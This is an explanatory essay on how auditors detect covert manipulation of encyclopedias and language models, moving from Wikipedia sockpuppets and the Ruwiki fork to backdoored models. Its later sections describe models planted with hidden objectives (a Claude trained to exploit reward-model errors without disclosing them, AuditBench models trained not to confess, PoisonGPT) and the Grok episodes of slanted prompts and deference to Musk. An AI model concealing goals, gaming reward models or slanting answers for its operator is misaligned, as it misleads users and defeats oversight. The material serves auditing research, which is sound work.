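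The public can no longer use WikiScanner's method on the English Wikipedia. Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025), in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*, report that the site now shows a temporary account name instead of the IP address. According to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the change was due on 4 November 2025 and restricts who can view the addresses.

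WikiScanner could never trace editors who logged in, and some of them run several accounts, known as sockpuppets, so that one person looks like many. Administrators who cannot see IP addresses have to look for similarities in writing style and behaviour by hand, as *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) explains. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, tried to automate this. For each past investigation, they trained a model on edits from the person's most active account, then tested whether it could identify edits from the same person's other accounts. The only inputs for each edit were the article's title and the editor's short note describing the change. Because a single account provides little text, they first trained the model on about 12,000 other investigations so that it would adapt quickly to a new person.

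The model found 71% of the sockpuppet edits, and 69% of its flags were correct. About a third of the edits in the data came from sockpuppets. The share across Wikipedia is far smaller, so searching the whole site would produce many more false alarms for each correct flag. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the method cannot replace human investigations, but can supply evidence or suggest whom to investigate. They also expect that manipulators may use language models to rewrite their edits and hide their style.

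### Eighty-six blocked editors

If writing style is unreliable, investigators can look at what the accounts edit and which sources they add. Miller, Smith and colleagues (2022) did this in *Information Warfare and Wikipedia*, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, and the technology company CASM. They started with the English Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian war, which 1,766 users had edited by March 2022. Wikipedia had blocked 89 of those users for various reasons. The researchers excluded three malfunctioning bots, which left 86 users, of whom 41 were suspected sockpuppets.

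The researchers first mapped the 86 editors' other activity, which came to 794,771 revisions on 332,990 pages. They then linked editors who had worked on the same pages and looked for tight groups. In one group, three editors overlapped heavily on airports and commercial aviation. The report also quotes an administrator who had noticed two accounts with similar interests that rarely edited the same article. One edited the iPhone 12 page and the other edited the iPhone 13 page, possibly to avoid scrutiny. Neither account's history would look odd on its own.

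Analysts then checked every website cited in the 681 edits that the 86 editors had made to the article on the war. They found 22 edits that added links to state-sponsored or state-affiliated outlets, and judged 16 of them to be contentious and consistent with Kremlin narratives. Some inserted Kremlin press releases, while others changed the wording to make pro-Western accounts seem less objective. The analysts also found a new lead, an unblocked editor who had added the same link as two known sockpuppets, in almost the same words as one of them.

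A search for state-affiliated links across everything the 86 blocked editors had edited found 2,421 edits on 667 pages. This count is less informative than it sounds, because editors evidently cite Russian news agencies for ordinary news too. The page with the most such edits, 243, was a list of traffic collisions, and the article on the 2021 Formula One season had 24. Miller and colleagues did not compare the blocked editors with unblocked ones, so we cannot tell whether 22 edits out of 681 is unusual. They also say that overlapping edits do not prove coordination.

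*Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia* (Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, added the missing comparison by collecting edits to pages about Ukraine from 855 blocked and 1,133 unblocked editors. The researchers computed embeddings of the text before and after each change, averaged these for each editor, and grouped editors whose changes were similar. Most of the 176 groups reflected the page or topic their editors worked on, and the method did not separate blocked from unblocked editors.

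Six small groups were more revealing because they contained accounts that shared a controller or a range of IP addresses. In one group, edits from seven addresses in the same range removed a link to the article on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which Russian-controlled forces shot down in 2014, and the edits were almost identical. Grouping accounts by topic alone had mostly found people with a common interest, but the accounts here also slanted their edits in the same direction and repeated the same change.

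### How researchers took Ruwiki apart

Knowing which side an edit favours does not reveal who ordered it. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) draws on interviews with 13 expert editors who maintained English articles on the war. The editors described disruption by some accounts aligned with Russia and others aligned with Ukraine, but the study found no evidence of a state-sponsored operation. Biased or false information often took longer to find and remove on less prominent pages, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. An article about a single dam would usually be one of those pages.

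Ruwiki is a better test of the method because its operator is known. It is a fork (a separately developed copy) of the Russian Wikipedia. Vladimir Medeyko, a former head of the Russian Wikimedia organisation, launched it in June 2023 and openly adapts it to Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) identifies what Ruwiki's editors changed in its first months.

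Wikipedia's volunteers had also kept editing, so comparing the current articles on the two sites would have made their new edits look like Ruwiki's work. The software that both sites use gives each saved version an identifying number and records the number of the version before it. The researchers searched Wikipedia's history for the pair of numbers belonging to the latest version of each Ruwiki article. If they found it, nobody at Ruwiki had changed the article. Otherwise, they went back through Ruwiki's history to the last version that Wikipedia also had, and compared Ruwiki's current text with that version to find what Ruwiki's editors had changed.

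The comparison is a diff, a list of the text added, deleted or altered between two versions. A plain diff treats an altered sentence as one deletion and one unrelated insertion. The researchers paired such sentences using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. They counted two sentences as versions of each other if their similarity exceeded 0.6.

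The mining articles illustrate what this threshold does. A common way to calculate similarity is

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer sentence.

Changing "4,000" to "400" in "The dam released 4,000 cubic metres of waste." removes a comma and a zero, so the edit distance is 2. The sentence has 45 characters, so the similarity is about 0.96, and the diff lists the pair as a changed sentence. "Villagers blocked the road in protest." and "Agitators held the road hostage." have a similarity of only about 0.45, so the diff lists one as deleted and the other as inserted. The auditor sees the change in both cases. This diff always shows the missing zero, whereas embedding similarity can fail to detect it.

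The researchers checked 1,925,452 pages. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 of them, or 1.75%, and another 0.92% were unavailable on Ruwiki. Nearly half of the changed articles differed only in elements such as formatting, references or tags. The editors had concentrated on popular and disputed articles. The changed articles accounted for 14.2% of page views on the Russian Wikipedia, and Wikipedians reverted edits to them almost twice as often as edits to the unchanged ones.

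The topic was even clearer, since Ruwiki had changed 77.5% of the pages linked to both Russia and Ukraine. The direction of the changes was clear from the sources. Russian government websites were among those that editors added most often, and Ukrainian government websites were among those they deleted most often.

To see what the changes had in common, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarise the edits to each article in at most 40 words. They converted the summaries into embeddings and used a standard algorithm to sort them into eight clusters. GPT-4o-mini then named and described each cluster after reading 20 examples. When the same model checked the summaries against their clusters' descriptions, it judged that only 78.1% fitted. The lowest rate was 1.6%, for "LGBT Rights and History", which was mostly a collection of unrelated changes. The researchers therefore had the model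 reassign the summaries that didn't fit, with "Other changes" as an option, which raised the overall fit to 92%.

| Type of change | Share of changed articles |
|---|---|
| Territorial claims | 24.19% |
| Updates to metadata | 18.24% |
| Cultural metadata, such as age labels | 11.77% |
| Terminology about the war | 11.24% |
| Removal of notices advising caution when editing | 10.37% |
| Other changes | 10.16% |
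| Descriptions of sanctions | 8.23% |
| Legal labels on medicines | 5.32% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.48% |

Territorial claims, war terminology and sanctions together make up about 44%. That figure is convincing as a rough estimate because the locations and sources also support it. The 92% figure is weaker evidence because one model wrote the summaries, named the clusters and judged the fit.

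The clustering would also be a poor way to find something as small as the mining dispute. The researchers clustered 30,599 articles, so 200 altered mining articles would have made up 0.65% of the total and might well have ended up among the roughly 3,100 under "Other changes". An auditor looking for small campaigns would need finer groups, such as those of Prieto Chavana and colleagues, which could contain as few as five editors.

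The study omits pages that exist only on Ruwiki because the researchers took their list of titles from Wikipedia. They expect such pages to be few, since writing a new article takes more work than altering an old one. That assumption is reasonable for human editors but poor for a language model, which can produce a new article as easily as it can rewrite an old one.

### Signs of a working routine

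Ruwiki's edits also clustered at certain times. In August 2023, 53% of them fell on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, against 40% on the Russian Wikipedia. If edits were spread evenly over the week, 27% would fall in those hours. One explanation is that Ruwiki pays its editors, who work during the day. Another, from Trokhymovych and colleagues, is that Wikipedia's editors may live in more time zones, so their working days overlap less.

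Other evidence supports the first explanation. Medeyko had promised paid editors before the launch, and a limited group of approved people maintains the site, according to Victoria's opinion piece, *Russian Wiki-fork flails, failing readers and editors*. Medeyko told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the process starts with "deleting everything that raises even the slightest doubt" and later involves consulting lawyers. The newspaper also found a few very active accounts. One, Beginner6767, had cut information from several articles a day since June 2023 and removed links to independent media. Another had removed prisoners' descriptions of torture. The office hours alone would not have shown which explanation was right, but they fit what the operator had said about its staff.

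### The words that separate two versions

Clusters describe changes in broad terms. Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, looked for the particular words that distinguish the two encyclopedias. They took the 13,048 articles in the three clusters about the war and kept the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the changed passages. They then measured the difference in vocabulary with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If O is the original text and C the changed one, the divergence is

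D(O ‖ C) = Σ p(word | O) × log₂ [p(word | O) / p(word | C)],

where p(word | O) is the word's share of all the words in O. The sum is the average number of extra bits per word that a computer needs to store the original text with a code designed for the changed text. It is zero if both use every word equally often. Each word's own term in the sum is its contribution, and ranking words by contribution shows which ones set the original apart. Swapping O and C gives the words that set the changed version apart.

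Suppose that the passages about the roadblock contained only three different words.

| Word | Share in original | Share in altered text | Contribution to D(O ‖ C) | Contribution to D(C ‖ O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| villagers | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 × log₂ 2 = 0.40 | 0.2 × log₂ ½ = −0.20 |
| road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| agitators | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 × log₂ ⅓ = −0.16 | 0.3 × log₂ 3 = 0.48 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

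The most distinctive word is "villagers" in the original and "agitators" in the altered text. "Road" is the most common word in both, but it contributes nothing because its share has not changed. Words rank high on this measure when they are both frequent and unevenly used, so a rare word that appears once in only one version will not reach the top of the list.

For the real articles, the divergence was 0.684 bits from the original's side and 0.415 from Ruwiki's. Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb suggest that Ruwiki's more limited vocabulary may explain the gap. The lists of words are more useful than these totals. About 20% of the roughly 50 most distinctive words in the original named the war directly, such as "invasion" and "aggression". Ruwiki's list had none of these, and 14% of it were euphemisms or words that accompany them, as in "special military operation". Another 20% of Ruwiki's list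 were new names for Ukrainian places that Russia controls or claims, including Krasnoarmeysk ("Red Army") for a district that Ukraine had renamed in 2016.

Three template sentences distorted the first run of the analysis. Ruwiki's editors had inserted them in many articles about Ukrainian places, and they supplied 52% of Ruwiki's most distinctive words. The researchers wanted to study vocabulary, so they removed the copies, and only 58% of Ruwiki's top 50 words stayed the same. For an auditor, the copies may be better evidence than the vocabulary, because volunteers rarely describe hundreds of villages in identical sentences. Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb suggest that paid staff may have been following guidelines.

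The study started from articles that Trokhymovych and colleagues had already classified as about the war, so it describes a distortion that others had found. Ranking the words in all of Ruwiki's changes would have mixed war terms with labels for medicines and age restrictions.

### Which signals carry over to AI-written text

Ruwiki was an unusually easy case because it shared numbered versions with Wikipedia, kept its own history, and had altered a far larger share of its articles than the operator of the invented encyclopedia did. If a model writes an encyclopedia from scratch, there is no shared version to compare against, and a sentence-by-sentence diff would mark almost everything as new. The auditor first has to match claims by meaning, as in the comparisons of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, and then look for patterns among the discrepancies.

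Comparison by topic is the easiest part to apply to AI-generated text. Trokhymovych and colleagues compared a change rate of 77.5% for one group of pages with 1.75% overall, and an auditor can similarly compare the rate of refuted claims on one topic with the overall rate. The auditor needs only the published text and a reference to check it against.

The direction of the errors can also be studied here, though it needs more care. A language model can label which party each discrepancy helps. But the calculation that gave 235 errors out of 270 depends on ordinary errors being neutral, and they may not be. If the company publishes ten reports for every leaflet from the villagers, a model that learns from both will tend to repeat the company's side without being instructed to. The auditor can test for this with a matched control, a comparable topic in which the operator has no known interest.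 If articles on other mining disputes favour the companies just as strongly, the cause is probably the training data or the available sources.

The same caution applies to sources. Citing Russian state media in an article about traffic collisions was not a sign of manipulation, and neither is citing a company report in an article about a mine. It would be suspicious if company reports replaced the inspector's measurements much more often in this dispute than in similar ones.

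Wording can be informative even without a reference. An auditor can rank words by how much they contribute to the divergence between the encyclopedia's articles on this dispute and its articles on other mining disputes, and see whether "agitators" is near the top. Place names and the company's name would also rank high, so a person would have to read the list. Repeated phrases are weaker evidence here than they were on Ruwiki, because language models reuse stock sentences without being asked to. A repeated phrase is of interest only if the encyclopedia rarely uses it elsewhere.

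When a model writes the text, office hours and the identity of editors are mostly lost as clues. A model can rewrite 200 articles in the middle of the night, and the timestamps would show only when somebody ran the job. All the articles have the same author, so there are no accounts to link, and the prose will have the model's style no matter who wrote the instructions. Human habits would be visible only if employees edited the text by hand and the site recorded their edits.

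Often there is no public edit history either, or the operator hides it, as Ruwiki later did with its changes. Wikipedia is an exception, and its public investigations and community tools give outsiders useful leads, as Mantzarlis (2026) explains in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*. For an AI encyclopedia, an auditor can make a substitute for the edit history by saving a copy of the site every week, much as Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded Grokipedia. The copies could show that the articles on the dam all changed in the week before a court hearing while those on other dams did not, though they would not show the hour of an edit.

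Chatbots publish no text to save, so the auditor has to ask them the same questions at regular intervals. Because their answers vary from one attempt to the next, the auditor has to ask each question many times before treating a difference as a change. Saved copies and answers are useful only if the auditor began collecting them before the operator made the alterations. If the 200 articles favoured the company from the day the encyclopedia opened, every weekly copy would contain the same distortion.

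## The case for treating the distortion as a backdoor in the model

An auditor who has no earlier copies of the encyclopedia can still examine the model that wrote it. The condition that sets off a backdoor's hidden behaviour is called the trigger. It may be a password, in which case the model works normally until a request contains it. If a model writes accurately about everything except one dispute over a dam, the dispute is the trigger and favouring the company is the hidden behaviour.

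On this view the 200 altered articles have a single cause, and an auditor who finds it in the model or its training data has explained them all. The same cause would explain distortions in articles the model has yet to write and in private chats that no outsider can collect. The auditor doesn't need an independent account of the spill and can look before the operator publishes anything. The finding may also be better evidence of intent, because training documents written to make a model favour one mining company are harder to explain as a mistake than a wrong figure in an article.

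An auditor who can query the model can also run experiments. They can ask for the same account of the roadblock twice, changing only the company's name from the real one to an invented one. If "agitators" keeps appearing only with the real name, the name made the difference. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that Anthropic's model Claude gave lower odds that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Such an effect would be hard to establish from published articles, because they seldom come in pairs that differ only in a name.

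### PoisonGPT and the limits of the analogy

An early demonstration looked very much like a backdoor. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin (2023) altered the open model GPT-J-6B so that it got one fact wrong. According to the AI Incident Database, when asked who was first to set foot on the moon, the altered model named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong. Its other answers were normal. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic language benchmark, differed from the original model's by only 0.1%.

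That figure is less striking than it sounds, because a test of toxic language would not be expected to detect an error about the moon. Huynh and Hardouin also worked for a company about to launch a tool for tracing where models come from, so they had an interest in alarming their readers. But Alber and colleagues trained corrupted medical models that matched clean ones even on medical benchmarks, which is stronger evidence for the same point.

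A distortion about the mine would probably go unnoticed for the same reasons. Few requests concern the dam, and no standard benchmark covers it. The analogy is weaker in other respects, because the trigger is a broad subject instead of a fixed phrase. This helps the auditor in one way, since many questions about the dispute will set off the behaviour and the auditor doesn't have to guess the exact wording. But some methods of finding backdoors search for a small change to the input that greatly changes the output, and there may be no such change here. A question about the valley's drinking water might bring out the slant while one about the company's share price does not.

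The hidden behaviour is also harder to recognise. If a backdoor makes a model insert a security flaw into code, an expert can point to the flaw, but a paragraph that calls the villagers agitators is plausible and may contain no false statements.

The slant may be a matter of degree as well. Suppose that the model uses "agitators" in 30% of its accounts of roadblocks at other mines and in 45% of its accounts of this one. No single answer reveals the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard test at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

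n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

accounts of this roadblock and another 160 of the others. With a backdoor that always produced the same strange sentence, one answer would be enough.

### Searching the training data

If the operator trained the model to favour the company, the material that taught it to do so should be somewhere in its training data. An auditor with access to the data can search for suspicious passages, read them in full, and check whether the model behaves as they would lead one to expect. The auditor can search by keyword or use embeddings to rank documents by how close they are in meaning to a query.

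Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested such searches in an auditing game, in which some researchers hide something in a model and others try to find it. They trained a version of Claude on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained Claude to exploit 47 of these errors without disclosing it. Claude began to exploit the other five too, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of scoring well with reward models and not just 47 separate habits.

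The auditors with data access received 4.5 million texts, and one in 10,000 of the general training texts was an invented document. By the rule of three, someone would need to read about 30,000 of those texts at random for a 95% chance of finding one. Searching by meaning was far quicker. The query "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" returned an invented document as the 20th result. Descriptions of particular errors, such as recommending popular movies, often worked as queries too. Examples of the behaviour itself usually failed, as did most keyword searches for particular errors.

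An auditor who already suspected that the model's answers about the mine were distorted could search the training data for the mine's name. They could then check how many documents about the dispute came from the company and whether anyone had added them deliberately. It is much harder to know what to search for without a particular topic in mind. The invented documents were also unusually conspicuous because they stated outright what the model was supposed to learn. Company press releases would look like ordinary web text, and might simply have been collected with the rest of the web.

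Finding nothing suspicious in the training data doesn't rule out a distortion either. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, both found that training data can seem harmless when screened and still make a model misbehave.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Whatever the training data looked like, the auditor can examine what happens inside the model as it writes. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and its activations after any layer form a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such lists to answer one yes-or-no question, for instance whether a statement is false. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe calculates

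score = w · h + b

and flags the statement if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers obtain w and b by fitting the probe to examples whose answers they know.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried this on two of the Chinese Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. The probes' training examples had nothing to do with China. In one pair, one instruction calls for accurate information and the other for inaccurate information, but both are followed by the same reply, that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, so the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction. The researchers set the threshold so that a probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat samples, then ran the probes on the models' answers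 about censored subjects.

The probes caught many of the falsehoods. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which they showed each model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked better than the probe with the larger model and roughly as well with the smaller one. Its results were also close to those of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model.

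Both results support the backdoor view, because they suggest that the models still had the correct information and that the censorship training had changed only what they wrote. In that case, the model can serve as the reference for checking its own output. Suppose the model learned the figure of 4,000 cubic metres from the inspector's report, and the operator later trained it to write 400. A probe might then flag the sentence even if the auditor had never seen the report. But if the operator had removed the report from the training data and left only the company's version, the model would not have learned a conflicting figure, and the probe would probably treat 400 like any true statement.

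The test was also easier than the mining case because it excluded ambiguous answers. Casademunt and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half of the relevant facts and contradicted none of them. They counted it as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned no more than half of the facts. They excluded the rest, and report that other definitions gave similar results. Under the main definition, they would have excluded an article that got nearly every fact right but dropped one zero from the volume of waste.

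A probe can only answer the question that its makers trained it on. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help when the auditor doesn't yet have a question. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of components called features, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed list of numbers for one feature, and each f is that feature's strength on the current token. Nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the training texts on which it is strongest. If one feature were strongest on the mining company's press releases and was also active whenever the model wrote about the villagers, an auditor would want to know why.

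In the auditing game, one researcher used an autoencoder to find the invented documents in 90 minutes. They gave the model the sentence about potentially concerning behaviours and looked through almost 200 of the most active features before reaching one that was strongest on texts about errors in reward models. However, the same sentence later worked as a query in a search that did not use the model, so Marks and colleagues are cautious about how much the autoencoder contributed. The autoencoder did succeed on some inputs where searching failed, such as a conversation in which the model had put chocolate in a recipe. On the Qwen models, Casademunt and colleagues found that most features merely reflected the words being processed and revealed little about the censored facts.

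### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Most of what a model contains is unrelated to the mine. An auditor who has a copy from before the suspect training can subtract one version from the other to remove what they share.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 models that had each received extra training on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 passages of unrelated web text through both versions of a model and recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j they calculated

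δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after training − hⱼ before training).

The baking lessons also affected how the model handled text about other things. The researchers found the words closest to each δ, which for a baking model included "culinary". They also added a magnified δ to the trained model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When they asked the baking model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a text on baking cakes.

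They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what the extra training was about. Other agents could only send prompts to the two versions and compare the replies. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject or purpose of the training, and higher grades required details.

| Information available to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
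|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Even a grade of 2 would help someone auditing the encyclopedia. An auditor who learned that its model had been specially trained on a dam could narrow the search from a million articles to a few hundred, without yet knowing which side the training favoured.

The method requires an earlier version of the model, which outsiders often lack, but it need not be the version from immediately before the training. In a smaller test with five sets of false facts, Minder and colleagues got similar results using the original model from before any chat training, so the difference between the two models included every change the developer had made since.

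A more serious problem is that the traces seem to come from the narrowness of the training. When every example is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes reduces the model's training errors, so the model learns one. The traces became much weaker when the researchers added unrelated text equal to just a tenth of the training documents. With equal amounts of unrelated text and training documents, no agent averaged more than 2. General chat training left little or no trace. Companies usually train their models on many subjects at once, so material about one mine could easily be mixed with thousands of other topics even if nobody was trying to hide it. Marks and colleagues also briefly tried a different form of model comparison on their own model and found that it did not help.

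### Four teams with different access

The auditing game gives some evidence about which kind of access matters most. None of the four teams knew what the researchers had hidden. Three teams had the model and its training data, while the fourth, whose members came from outside Anthropic, could only query the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
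| 1 | Model and data | Autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and data | Conversations with the model, then autoencoder features | 31 |
| 3 | Model and data, but no autoencoders | Queries, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find them | Over 70 |

The first three teams all uncovered the hidden objective. The fourth did not, and identified less than 15% of the behaviours that resulted from it. Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to the model's internals, since Team 3 had both but never used the internals. It questioned the model, noticed suspicious terms such as "reward model" in the replies, and planned to search the data for them. It found the documents slightly sooner by searching for an invented person's name that happened to recur in them.

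Team 4 could have succeeded, because the model would describe all 52 errors if asked directly about the fictional Oxford study that first listed them. But the team never learned of the study. An outside auditor of the encyclopedia's model would be in a similar position, able to ask any number of questions but with no reason to ask about a dam.

Four teams of different sizes are too few for firm conclusions about any technique. The game may also have been too easy for the teams with data, because the documents explicitly stated the information behind the hidden objective. If the slant had come from thousands of mildly favourable articles, the teams would have had no single document to find.

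### Fifty-six altered models

A larger comparison used an AI agent instead of human teams, because an agent can repeat the same investigation many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Several resemble narrow distortions. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, another summarises information in ways that promote itself, and a third becomes sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways and trained all 56 resulting models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

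With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the altered model then continued. White-box tools helped only with some models. In one set of investigations, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation once in 16 attempts by conversation, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 times with the best black-box tools.

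These results seem to conflict with those of Minder and colleagues, whose agent did far better when it could use the model's internals. One likely reason is that the white-box tools in AuditBench examined the altered model without subtracting an earlier version. The researchers also trained half of the models on equal numbers of general conversations and examples of the hidden behaviour, which should weaken the traces. Naming the exact behaviour is also harder than naming the subject of the training.

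The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. With the hardest group, which had learned from examples and then received stronger training against confessing, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An operator could use either kind of training, so a tool's success on one group is a poor guide to how well it would work in practice.

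All 56 models had something to find, so these success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a model with nothing to find. False accusations may be a problem, because one tool meant to make models more honest often led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those. The test was also generous because it allowed ten guesses per model, while a newspaper could hardly publish ten accusations against the encyclopedia's operator in the hope that one was true.

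### From planted models to real ones

Planted models are useful because researchers know the right answer, but their distortions may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow training can leave traces that a real product would not have. Researchers also often train planted models specifically to resist questioning, so a real distortion might be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the problem of training traces in their own models, and add that their main results all come from a single original model.

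The censored Qwen models are a better guide, since nobody built them to test auditors. Probes trained on facts about topics such as whales still detected falsehoods about Chinese politics, which is good evidence that the method can transfer. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also studied released models, and did not need an earlier version of any of them. They trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on Qwen and Meta's Llama together to separate the features the two models share from those found in only one. One feature unique to Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and one unique to Llama represented American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature made the model write propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the model's answer more truthful.

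Most of the features that the method flagged did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so someone still has to sort through them. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but features for narrower subjects, such as Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared only in some. That is discouraging for an auditor looking for a distortion as narrow as one about a dispute over a single dam. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim to know whether the features came from deliberate training or from the data, and it would be odd to assume that someone at Meta had introduced American exceptionalism on purpose.

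The evidence from real models thus concerns major political subjects, on which a model has probably learned much from many sources. For something as narrow as the mine, the only evidence comes from models in which researchers planted a distortion, and the results vary widely. Lamerton and Roger's model, which favoured one politician under a private condition, also had a planted distortion. A failed search would not prove that a model has no backdoor, and there are mathematical proofs that no efficient search can find some backdoors.

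A successful inspection also covers only the model the auditor was given, and the operator may use a different one to write the encyclopedia. Huynh and Hardouin point out that even publishing a model's training data and code would not prove that the model was produced from them. Small variations in hardware and software make it practically impossible to repeat the training and get exactly the same weights, and for a large model, repeating it would often cost too much anyway.

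## The case for opening the production process

An auditor who compares texts, studies changes or examines a model starts from a finished product and tries to work out how it came about. It would be simpler if outsiders could see how the operator produces the articles and who can change them.

Suppose the distortion comes from one line in the system prompt that tells the model to rely on the company's reports whenever it writes about the dam. An investigator with only the published articles would have to find the right 200 among a million, show that their errors favour the company, and rule out one-sided sources as the cause. With access to the prompt, the investigator could find the line in about a minute and would also learn that a person wrote it on purpose.

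Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety tests. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and so missed what went wrong earlier. Many risks also depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo stood to benefit from this conclusion, because it was preparing to work as an evaluator inside AI companies. But the point about procedures also applies to the encyclopedia.

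### Published instructions and the Grok episodes

If the operator published its system prompts and dated every change, anyone could read the line about the dam. Three episodes involving Grok in 2025 suggest how much this would help.

In February, users who asked Grok 3 about misinformation on X looked at its prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking for approval, and that the company had removed it once people pointed it out. He also said that xAI deliberately let users see its prompts, though the company did not yet publish them itself.

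In May, the problem was easy to notice because Grok brought up South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that the unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and promised extra checks on changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

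In July, users could see the searches that Grok 4 ran before answering. When they asked for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it looked up Musk's posts. The programmer Simon Willison repeated the experiment and found no instruction in the prompt to do this. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that because xAI had made it, it should find out what xAI or Musk thought. xAI then published a revised prompt, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

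A published prompt would have exposed the February line immediately. It would have exposed the May change only if the public copy updated automatically with the one in use. In July it would have revealed nothing, because the behaviour came from the model. In each case, outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of how the behaviour arose. These are only the episodes that people noticed, so we can't use them to estimate how often this kind of visibility works.

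The published prompt may also differ from the one the operator uses. An auditor can test for this if the same model is available without the operator's instructions. The auditor gives that model the published prompt, asks it for many accounts of the roadblock, and compares these with accounts from the live product. If "agitators" is much more common in the live product, something unpublished is affecting the answers, such as a second instruction or a filter.

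### Edit logs and the Grokipedia halt

A complete edit log records the old and new text of every change, the time, and the person or program that made it. It might show that an employee's account changed 4,000 cubic metres to 400 in forty articles on one afternoon. But if the model wrote 400 in the first place, the log would contain no such change.

Grokipedia has a more limited log. Each article lists the changes that readers or Grok have suggested, with the decision on each. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, published by Lawfare in August, DiResta and Robertson (2026) report finding suggestions in these lists that had been waiting for more than six weeks, although the median decision had once taken about three minutes. At first they wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they suggested an uncontroversial update, that SpaceX had sold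 shares to the public. That suggestion also went unanswered.

They then examined 225,496 suggestions across 34,519 pages. Decisions had stopped around 24 April, with 13,002 suggestions still pending. The articles also seemed to have stopped changing. The Internet Archive had copies of about 480 pages from both before and after that date, and the text of each page was unchanged. xAI had not announced the halt.

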